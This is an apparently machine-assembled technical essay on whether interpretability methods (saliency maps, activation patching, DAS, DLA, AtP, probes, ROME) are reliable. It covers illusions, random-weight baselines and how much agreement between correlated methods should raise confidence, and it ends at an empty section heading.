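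A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that a classifier supposedly relied on for its answer. Some methods compute the map from the ordinary gradient. Others instead use special rules to pass a relevance score back from the output to the pixels.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They compared a trained network's maps before and after replacing its weights with random ones, either in a single layer or in progressively more layers. The gradient of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so an explanation based on that gradient must change with the weights. They also compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to a 2024 review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided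 Grad-CAM depended on neither the weights nor the training data.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided-backpropagation maps identical when early layers changed. Even with the bug fixed, randomising the last layer left those maps the same. The paper tested eight families of modified rules, and all but DeepLIFT failed in their usual settings. Three of the failing methods (deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and a common setting of layer-wise relevance propagation) use essentially the same rule, so agreement among them would be little more evidence than the result of one.

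Their explanation for that rule takes five steps:

1. A neuron $i$ in one layer passes its relevance to the neurons in the layer before it, in proportion to their positive contributions. With $h_j$ for the activation of an earlier neuron $j$ and $w_{ij}$ for the weight between the two, the share that $j$ receives is

$$Z_{ji} = \frac{\max(0,\ w_{ij}h_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ w_{ik}h_k)}$$

2. The map for a class is therefore a product of matrices, $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r$, where the vector $r$ picks out the class.
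3. None of these matrices has a negative entry. Every column of $Z_1 Z_2$ is then a mixture of the columns of $Z_1$ with no negative weights, so it lies between them.
4. Each further matrix mixes the columns again and brings them closer together. Under mild conditions, they all end up pointing in one direction $c$.
5. The product is then $c\,\gamma^{\top}$ for some vector $\gamma$, and the map is $c\,(\gamma \cdot r)$. Choosing another class changes only the number in brackets. That number scales the whole map, and researchers rescale the maps before they look at them.

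This can happen fast. Suppose a network has two pixels and two classes, and every layer has the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6).

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

If the 0.4 becomes −0.4, the maps don't converge. After five layers they are almost at right angles.

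The pattern in the table also appears in real networks. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical once rescaled. Sixt and colleagues also compared the map for the right class with the map for a random class on 200 images, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. The index was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the converging methods had no discriminant validity, because each gave nearly the same result for two different traits.

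The team tested the explanation on DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. If the explanation is right, DeepLIFT should fail without this mixing. When the team removed the mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation because it sets negative values to zero on the way back, so it is not a plain product of matrices. It fails too, because it discards negative signals.

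Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons why few people had noticed. Nobody knows the correct map for an image, so researchers can easily blame the network for a strange one. The standard image collections show one kind of object per picture, and a map that outlines the only object looks right for whatever class a researcher asks about. Finally, for some uses it may not matter much that a map ignores the later layers. For example, simple local features in brain scans are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease.

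### What later work changed

Later tests have made these older results more specific. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that the maps from DeepLIFT and from all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified change when the network's weights are randomized. For integrated gradients on one image network, randomizing just the last layer brought the rank correlation between the original and new maps close to zero.

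*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with two objects and two networks, one trained to name the first object and the other to name the second. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted the object that each network had learned to name. This doesn't contradict the convergence argument, because the new test compares networks with different training, whose early layers can differ, while Sixt and colleagues asked about two classes in the same network. A map can depend on which features a network has learned without depending on which answer it is supposed to explain.

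### A direction that passes both tests

The saliency methods failed because they lost information on the way back to the pixels. Patching runs the real network forwards, so it seems safer, but it can endorse a direction that the model doesn't use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain the mistake, described earlier as a blend of two directions, with a network that has three neurons. For an input $x$, the neurons and the output are

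$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network returns its input $x$ through its third neuron. The first neuron varies with $x$ but does not affect the output, and the second could change the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches in activations from a run on $x = 5$. The activation is (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. The researcher patches only along the blend $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changing the first activation until its projection on $v$ matches that of the second. The projections are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5.

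| Patch | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Blend of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

A probe would also support the blend, since the activation along $v$ is always $x/\sqrt{2}$, which determines the input exactly. Probing gives correlational evidence and patching gives causal evidence, yet here both support the same wrong direction. The probe succeeds because of the first neuron and the patch because of the second. The error shows up in the last row of the table, where patching both neurons in full has no effect.

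Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer in a desired way. They trained two directions to make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. One was in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to matter little, and the other was in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the wrong name has the higher logit after patching.

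| Patch | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% |
| Only the part that the output matrix ignores | 0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% |

The two parts of the MLP direction had little effect separately but a large one together, as in the toy network. The residual stream direction lost little of its effect when the team removed the part that the name movers cannot read. Both directions worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so that test did not distinguish them. The team found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, where they trained directions that changed the model's answers to factual prompts. The effect again vanished when they patched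 only the readable part or the whole layer.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. A method that detects such "illusions" will therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

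The toy network shows why the definition is open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues point out that if the three axes are rotated suitably, the blend becomes the direction that carries the signal, and the other two new axes become the disconnected and dormant pair. The network's behaviour doesn't favour either set of axes. Their answer to this objection is that in a real transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with the residual stream, and there are good reasons to treat those as separate parts. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on a choice of components that patching cannot test.

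The GPT-2 result could also mean that the MLP layer contains two real signals about the order of the names that normally cancel, and that patching one of them upsets the balance. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they could train a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. Since a random layer has learned nothing about names, a trained direction's success is very weak evidence that the original layer has.

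### Effects larger than the whole

A newer paper looks at the size of these effects. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz ask how patching one learned direction can change the output more than patching the entire state that contains it, as in the 140.7% and 123.6% above. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states, $w$ the gradient of the metric, and $d$ a direction of length 1. To a first approximation, patching along $d$ changes the metric by

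$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

In their example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so patching everything gives 1. The direction halfway between the two vectors gives 1.207, and the perpendicular one gives −0.207. The first score isn't larger because the direction isolates the concept better. It is larger because the patch leaves out something that would have reduced it. If all prompts share one readout direction, and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the average change in the state, the largest possible effect is

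$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole state. The median angle just before the output was 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

Whether a method reaches this maximum depends on how it chooses its direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions on 90 tasks in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. When they trained the directions to raise the probability of the target answer, each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the effect of patching the whole state. When they changed only the objective, training the directions to match the whole-state effect, the median difference from that effect was 3.0%.

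In six smaller models, the first objective gave a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction changed the output although patching the whole state, alone or together with another part of the prompt, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median 4% as large as the effect of replacing the prompt. The larger effect at 16,489 locations is a bigger concern for researchers who rank methods by effect size. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods this way, the median score of DAS was two to three times that of whole-state patching.

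This comparison alone does not identify illusions. In the toy network, patching the blend has exactly the same effect as patching all three neurons. In GPT-2, patching either learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it, although Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in the residual stream faithful and the one in the MLP illusory. Patching the whole state shows how much of an effect the network produces by itself, but not what a direction represents.

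### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Tests with random weights helped reveal the problems with both the saliency maps and the MLP direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) applies the idea more widely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using standard statistics. They deliberately did not correct for testing thousands of brain locations at once.

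The team randomised all the weights of BERT, an older language model, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Two analyses still appeared to find sentiment in the model. Many directions in its activations correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the significant correlations, so the probe's result is more serious.

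The team then compared probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised copies:

| Probe | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better, though later layers tend upwards |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Location of place names, Pythia-160m | Even the input vectors do much better | The trained layers add a little, clearly so by the last layers |

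In the third test, the randomised copies kept the trained vectors for each token. A probe on those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and a probe on the output of the random layers explained about 38%.

A random layer still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "terrible" are negative. These results don't show that the trained models lack the information, but it is a mistake to credit the network with computing something that was already in its input. Different probes share this weakness, so several trained on the same layer would agree.

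Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, report a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items from a long list of learned features. Researchers judge them by how well they reconstruct the activations and by how well an automatic description predicts when each feature is active. In many settings, both measures were similar for trained Pythia models and for randomly initialised ones of the same size. A likely reason is that random networks also have features that respond to a single word, and these are easy to describe. Good scores on both measures are therefore weak evidence that the features matter to the model's computation. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the features are.

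Causal methods can also give wrong answers. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive searches of very small networks that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even when the weights were random. They also cite work on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm by matching the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. If the matching is flexible enough, a random network can pass the test. They attribute the problems with causal methods mainly to redundancy. When either of two pathways is enough to produce an answer, a circuit that contains only one of them can pass a faithfulness test perfectly, whichever one it is.

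### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In the last case, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They also developed ROME, which rewrites one fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that such edits can also work in layers where, according to tracing, the fact is not stored. A successful edit in the layer that tracing picks out is therefore weaker confirmation of the tracing result than it seems.

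Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. ROME changes an MLP layer's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^{\top}$, so for an activation $x$ the layer's output gains

$$(b \cdot x)\,a$$

Patching along a direction $v$, with activations $x'$ from another run, adds

$$(v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\,Wv$$

ROME's edits and patching both measure the activation along one direction and add a fixed vector scaled by that measurement. In GPT-2 XL, a slightly more general version of patching could closely imitate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. Most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the original output matrix ignores. Without that part, the imitation raised the probability of the new answer by less than a thousandth of the possible amount. An edit can therefore create a new pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

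Whether this counts as an error depends on the claim. Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome", and a late layer adds nothing. Tracing correctly gives the late layer a score of zero. A researcher can still edit that layer to add 5 to the logit of "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up, and the model will answer "Rome". Both results are correct, because tracing shows how the unmodified model produces its answer and editing shows where a change can override it. Makelov and colleagues agree that using a dormant pathway doesn't count against an edit, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

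It is a mistake to treat a successful edit as confirmation of where the fact is stored. If the edit would also have worked in many other layers, its success in the traced layer is hardly any evidence that the fact is stored there. For the same reason, tracing is hardly any evidence of which layer is best to edit, and someone choosing a layer would do better to try the edit in several and measure the results.

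### How far this applies to DLA, AtP and ablation

The convergence seen in saliency maps does not extend to AtP, ablation or DLA. Sixt and colleagues note that it can occur only in methods that modify the backward pass, not in plain gradients, integrated gradients or methods that remove parts of the input. AtP uses the plain gradient, and ablation removes parts of the network. DLA multiplies a head's output by a readout direction that reverses when the two names are swapped, so its scores depend on the answer by construction. Relevance patching, the alternative to AtP mentioned earlier, is closer to the methods that converge, and whether it is at risk depends on how its rules treat negative contributions.

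The bias towards heads that write long vectors, discussed earlier, is a milder version of the same problem. Comparing the head rankings for two unrelated behaviours would detect this bias, just as comparing the maps for two classes detected the problem above.

The subspace illusion appears in full when a researcher scores directions with DLA, zero ablation or AtP. In the three-neuron network with an input of 5, the activation along the blend is $5/\sqrt{2}$ and the output weight along it is $\sqrt{2}$, so DLA gives the blend a score of 5. Removing the blend changes the activation from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output from 5 to 0, so zero ablation also gives 5. AtP must give the same score because the network is linear. All three methods therefore attribute the entire output to a direction made of one neuron that is not connected to the output and one that is always silent. They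 also give 5 to the third neuron and −5 to the other blend, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, so only the sum of the three scores, 5, is right.

When the component is a whole head or layer, this blend can't arise, and patching the whole MLP layer in GPT-2 correctly showed almost no effect. But two heads in the same layer can cancel each other in a similar way. If one always adds 2 to the logit difference and the other always subtracts 2, all three methods give each head a large score. These scores accurately predict the effect of removing one head, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from them that the layer contributes to the behaviour.

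Random networks give more reason to doubt the agreement between methods than to doubt their scores. The scores change with the weights, and a model with random weights doesn't perform the task, so its average logit difference is close to zero and a researcher would have no behaviour to explain. But the algebra that makes DLA, AtP and ablation match on a direct path holds for any weights. The three methods should therefore still agree closely on the neurons of the last MLP layer in an untrained copy of GPT-2, apart from the effects of normalisation and the choice of baseline.

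Tracing is activation patching, so the gap between tracing and editing applies here too. A head's score measures the effect of replacing its output with the chosen baseline. A high score doesn't show that the head is the best place to change the behaviour, and a head that scores zero may be a good place to change it. Méloux and colleagues similarly argue that the effect of a specified intervention has one correct value, but that several incompatible accounts of the mechanism can be consistent with it.

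## How much agreement should raise confidence

Methods that can be wrong together may still provide evidence when they agree. In probability theory, how much their agreement should change confidence in a claim depends on how often they would agree if the claim were true and how often they would agree if it were false.

### Likelihood ratios

Suppose a method flags a head as important for some behaviour. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that flag if the head matters, divided by its probability if the head doesn't matter. By Bayes' rule,

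$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

If a researcher starts out 10% confident that the head matters, the odds are 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 makes the odds even, or 50%. A second method whose result must match the first by algebra has a ratio of 1, so its agreement leaves the researcher's confidence unchanged.

Ratios from several methods can be multiplied only if the methods are conditionally independent, meaning that once it is known whether the head matters, one method's result gives no further information about another's. Conditionally independent methods can still correlate strongly, because accurate methods are right about most heads and therefore agree on them. Methods are not conditionally independent if they tend to be wrong about the same heads.

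### Three flags and one shared assumption

In an invented example, each method has a 0.9 probability of flagging a head that matters and a 0.1 probability of flagging one that doesn't, and the methods' errors are independent of one another. But for one head in twenty, an assumption that all the methods share is false, and they all flag the head whether or not it matters.

For a single method, the probability of a flag is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.905 if the head matters and 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.145 if it doesn't. The ratio is 6.2. For three methods that all flag the head, it is

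$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.9^3 + 0.05}{0.95 \times 0.1^3 + 0.05} = \frac{0.743}{0.051} = 14.6$$

A researcher who treated the three flags as independent would cube the ratio of 6.2 (6.24 before rounding) and get 243. Starting from 10%, that would give 96% confidence instead of 62%.

| Methods that all flag the head | True ratio | Ratio if treated as independent | True confidence, from 10% | Confidence if treated as independent |
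|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 13.8 | 39 | 60% | 81% |
| 3 | 14.6 | 243 | 62% | 96% |
| 4 | 13.4 | 1,517 | 60% | 99% |
| 10 | 7.6 | about 90 million | 46% | over 99.99% |

Confidence that the head matters rises a good deal with the second flag, barely changes with the third, and falls slightly with the fourth. Four independent methods would often disagree even about a head that matters, but methods that share a false assumption agree every time. The probability that the assumption has failed for this head therefore rises with each flag, from 23% after one to 42% after three and 60% after ten.

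A fourth method that doesn't share the assumption is much more useful. If it has the same individual error rates and errs independently, its agreement multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the total to 131 and confidence to 94%.

If the shared failure happens with probability $f$, all the methods flag an unimportant head at least that often, so the ratio can never exceed $1/f$. Here that limit is 20, which raises a 10% probability to at most 69%, however many methods agree. Getting from 10% to 95% takes a ratio of 171, so $f$ would have to be below 0.6%. When three methods flag a head, the ratio is 67 if $f$ is 1% and only 7.5 if $f$ is 10%. Confidence therefore depends heavily on $f$, which papers seldom estimate.

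### When unanimity is suspicious

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in other fields. In its main example, archaeologists test whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy by looking for a trace element in the clay. The test is wrong 30% of the time. Also, 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element deliberately, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every test is positive, the probability of British origin rises to about 95% after five tests, then falls back towards 50%, reaching 62% after twenty.

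Gunn and colleagues also modelled police line-ups, using error rates from an eyewitness experiment. If 1% of line-ups are biased so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. They connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court of 23 judges to acquit any defendant they unanimously found guilty.

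The rule has a counterpart in the model of heads. Suppose three of four methods flag a head and the fourth doesn't. The shared failure would have made all four flag it, so the dissent rules that failure out. The ratio is then

$$\frac{0.9^3 \times 0.1}{0.1^3 \times 0.9} = 81$$

This is six times the ratio when all four methods flag the head. But the result depends on the failure producing a flag every time. If the failure instead makes each method flag the head with probability 0.9, the ratio is 16 when one method dissents and 20 when none do. A researcher therefore shouldn't prefer a split result in general, and should first ask whether the suspected failure would have affected the dissenting method.

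Interpretability papers rarely compare more than three or four methods, so the limit on how much confidence agreement can add matters more here than the eventual fall in confidence as agreement accumulates. Gunn and colleagues' example from cryptography is closer to this situation. A common test for prime numbers accepts a non-prime with probability at most 1/4, so 64 repetitions should reduce the risk to $4^{-64}$, or $2^{-128}$. But a memory error could make the program accept every number, and repeating the test cannot reduce that risk. They estimate the probability of such an error at $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ over a month, more than $2^{80}$ times larger than the intended risk.

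### Three methods that find nothing

Shared errors also weaken evidence that a component doesn't matter. Suppose that 20% of the heads that matter are redundant, so that all three methods miss them when testing one head at a time. The methods miss each of the others independently with probability 0.1, and correctly leave an unimportant head unflagged with probability 0.9. The ratio in favour of "doesn't matter" after three negative results is

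$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.8 \times 0.1^3 + 0.2} = \frac{0.729}{0.201} = 3.6$$

One negative result alone has a ratio of 0.9/0.28 = 3.2, so the second and third methods contribute almost nothing. Treating the three as independent would give 33. (Adding the shared false alarm from the earlier model changes none of these figures, because a head that all three methods leave unflagged cannot be a case of it.)

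If a researcher starts out 10% confident that the head matters, three negative results lower this to 3%, whereas three independent ones would lower it to 0.3%. The difference matters more for a whole circuit than for a single head. If 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered for a behaviour, all three methods would miss about three of them, and a researcher who claimed to have found the complete circuit would probably be wrong.

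### The effective number of methods

Statisticians often summarise dependence as an effective number of independent measurements. If $n$ methods have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of every pair correlate at $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

The average is therefore as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

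independent methods. With three methods and $\rho$ = 0.8, this is 3/2.6 = 1.15. Adding more methods with the same correlation can never raise it above $1/\rho$, or 1.25.

In this formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between the methods' *errors*, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their scores. Suppose the true effects vary across heads with a variance of 9, and each of three methods adds an independent error with a variance of 1. The scores of any two methods then correlate at 0.9, but the effective number is still 3 because the errors are uncorrelated. Putting 0.9 into the formula would give 1.07. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.983 between AtP and patching in Llama-3.1-70B can't be used as $\rho$.

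The formula also doesn't account for a bias that is the same for every head, since a constant doesn't affect a correlation. It describes averages of scores, so it can be misleading when applied to unanimous flags. In the model with the 5% shared failure, the methods' flags on unimportant heads correlate at 0.31, which gives an effective number of 1.85 for three methods and 2.07 for four. But three flags are only as strong evidence as 1.46 independent ones (the logarithm of 14.6 divided by the logarithm of 6.2), and four flags are slightly weaker evidence than three. The formula can't represent this drop because the effective number always rises with $n$.

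### When varied evidence helps

Philosophers have studied a more general claim, the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to it. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability $r$, in which case its reports are always correct. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report at random with probability $a$, whether or not the hypothesis is true. They compared two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. In a simplified version of the model, the two reports from one instrument give stronger support whenever $(1-a)(1-r)$ is more than one half.

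An instrument that reports at random would probably give inconsistent results, so a repeated result is a sign that the instrument is reliable. Repeating a result on one instrument can therefore raise confidence more than a report from a second instrument that may itself be unreliable.

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objected that unreliable sources in science rarely report at random. Someone who computes a correlation twice from the same unsuitable data gets the same misleading number both times. He therefore replaced the random reports with a systematic bias, so an unreliable source always errs in the same direction. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, and two independent sources are always better than one. The table gives likelihood ratios for both models with $a$ = 0.1.

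| Evidence | Source reliable with probability 0.2 | Source reliable with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One positive report | 3.5 | 16 |
| Two reports, independent sources | 12.3 | 256 |
| Two reports, one source that is random when unreliable | 26 | 151 |
| Two reports, one source that is biased when unreliable | 3.5 | 16 |

Claveau's version fits scoring methods better, because running one again on the same prompt gives the same score. Bovens and Hartmann's version partly applies when a researcher repeats a method on new prompts. Noise would vary across prompts, so a stable score is evidence against noise, but not against a bias that recurs on every prompt.

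Claveau also considered partly independent sources and found cases in which more independence gives weaker support, but only when the researcher thinks each source has less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. In some of these cases, a second positive report lowers confidence because it suggests that both sources are biased. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that these exceptions come from an inconsistent way of measuring partial independence, and shows that they disappear under a simpler measure. Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions remain because they don't depend on the original measure. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) changes the model again by letting reliable sources sometimes err and unreliable ones carry some information. According to Landes, exceptions occur in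 that version too.

These results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how sources fail. A researcher comparing scoring methods can often work out how those methods fail, since the formulas are known. Knowing this is a better guide than a general rule favouring variety.

Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, defend the use of several methods without relying on Bayesian assumptions. Their model comes from the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who estimated household incomes in Philadelphia in the 1890s by four doubtful methods and relied on the agreement of at least three. Suppose a question has four possible answers and a researcher has three methods. One is always right and the other two give random answers, but the researcher doesn't know which is the good one. Picking one method at random gives the right answer 8 times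 in 16. Taking the most common answer, with ties broken at random, gives the right answer 9 times in 16. Heesen and colleagues prove that taking the most common answer is never worse than picking a method at random, even when only one method is good and many are useless.

The proof assumes that the methods err independently, and Heesen and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work. If the two guessing methods in the example always make the same guess, they outvote the good method whenever they are wrong, and the majority is right only 4 times in 16, which is worse than picking a method at random. They suggest that methods which almost always give the same answer should count as one, which raises the success rate in this example to 10 in 16. By the same reasoning, AtP and activation patching should count as one vote against a joint ablation that contradicts them.

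In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin proposes withholding judgement when the methods disagree. He argues that, for a researcher who doesn't know which method to trust, this has a higher expected utility than choosing an answer. This is sensible advice for disputed heads, but it doesn't protect against a shared error, because a shared error makes the methods agree.

### Counting joint errors on known circuits

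To replace the invented 5% with a measured figure, researchers need models in which they know which components matter. Tracr provides such models by compiling short programs into transformers. But most of the weights in a compiled model are zero, and each feature has its own place in the activations, so a method's errors on compiled models may not resemble its errors on an ordinary language model.

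In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 taken from compiled programs and one from a simplified indirect-object circuit. During training, they swapped the activations of individual components between inputs. The output had to change in the way the circuit specified if the component was inside the circuit, and stay the same otherwise. In tests on 11 tasks, these models resembled normally trained ones more closely than models compiled directly from programs did.

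To estimate shared false alarms, a researcher would run several methods on these models, set a threshold for each, and count how often they wrongly flag the same component. The invented model predicts these counts for 1,000 components outside the circuit:

| Wrongly flagged by | Count with the 5% shared failure | Count if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One particular method | 145 | 145 |
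| Two particular methods | 60 | 21 |
| All three methods | 51 | 3 |

The methods have the same individual error rates in both columns, so ranking them by accuracy can't distinguish the columns. The number of components that all three flag is close to the shared failure rate. Counting components inside the circuit separately would give the rate of shared misses.

Gupta and colleagues compared the accuracy of five methods. AtP did poorly, but a version of AtP that uses integrated gradients was a strong competitor to ACDC, which searches by direct patching. Patching evidently doesn't share all of AtP's errors.

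Their models would probably understate joint errors that have two other causes. The training defines the circuit by swapping activations, so a component outside it can still contribute a constant. Zero ablation might flag such a component, and whether that counts as an error depends on the baseline. Training also swaps components outside the circuit one at a time, so it could miss a redundant pair.

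When the true circuit is unknown, disagreement between two methods gives only a lower limit on their error. If two methods claim to measure the same thing and disagree about 20% of heads, at least one is wrong about each of those heads, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because both may also be wrong about heads on which they agree. The two attribution methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* agreed only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.61 depending on the model, so they often err separately or measure different things.

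Bayat Makou and colleagues note that, when compared with the hand-built indirect-object circuit, different combinations of method and metric recover different parts of it, and none recovers all of it. Some combinations therefore find parts that others miss, and pooling their results would give a more complete list. However, researchers built that circuit using ablation and related methods, so comparing against it can't reveal an error that those methods share with the ones under test.

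### What researchers gain by combining methods

Combining methods gives indirect evidence about how correlated their errors are. If the errors have equal variance, averaging $n$ methods multiplies the expected squared error by $1/n_{\text{eff}}$. Averaging three methods would cut it by 67% if their errors were uncorrelated, but by only 13% at $\rho$ = 0.8.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) tried this on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scoring connections in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They averaged the scores from AtP and two versions of it that use integrated gradients. They also used edge pruning, which trains a mask over all the connections together, starting from the scores of one of the gradient methods. The table gives the benchmark's average faithfulness scores, where higher is better.

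| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single gradient method | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

Averaging the three gradient methods was no better overall than using the best of them. All three approximate the same patching score, so their errors may be strongly correlated, which would explain this result. But the result doesn't prove that they are, because the methods also differ a lot in quality, scoring roughly 0.8, 1.4 and 1.6 individually. Their average does better than a typical one of the three, so their errors can't be identical. Adding edge pruning clearly improved the result, although edge pruning alone accounts for about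 two thirds of the improvement.

No one can calculate $\rho$ from these figures, because faithfulness is not a squared error. On the benchmark's other measure, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, combining all four did no better than the single gradient method. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) summarise the competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. They call combining methods promising but find no clear winner, because the best method depends on the measure.

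They also compared five variants of AtP with a known circuit from InterpBench. The variants scored between 0.71 and 0.81, against 0.44 for random scores. The two that use integrated gradients had the lowest and highest scores, so approximating patching more closely did not reliably bring the result closer to the true circuit. Plain AtP scored 0.78 with a mean baseline and 0.73 with contrasting prompts. In GPT-2 small, where the benchmark grades circuits by patching from contrasting prompts, the mean baseline did far worse, with a distance of 0.29 against 0.03. The differences on the known circuit are small and come from a single model, but they are a reason not to assume that a method that does well on the patching test has found the right components.

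### Why more data does not remove a shared error

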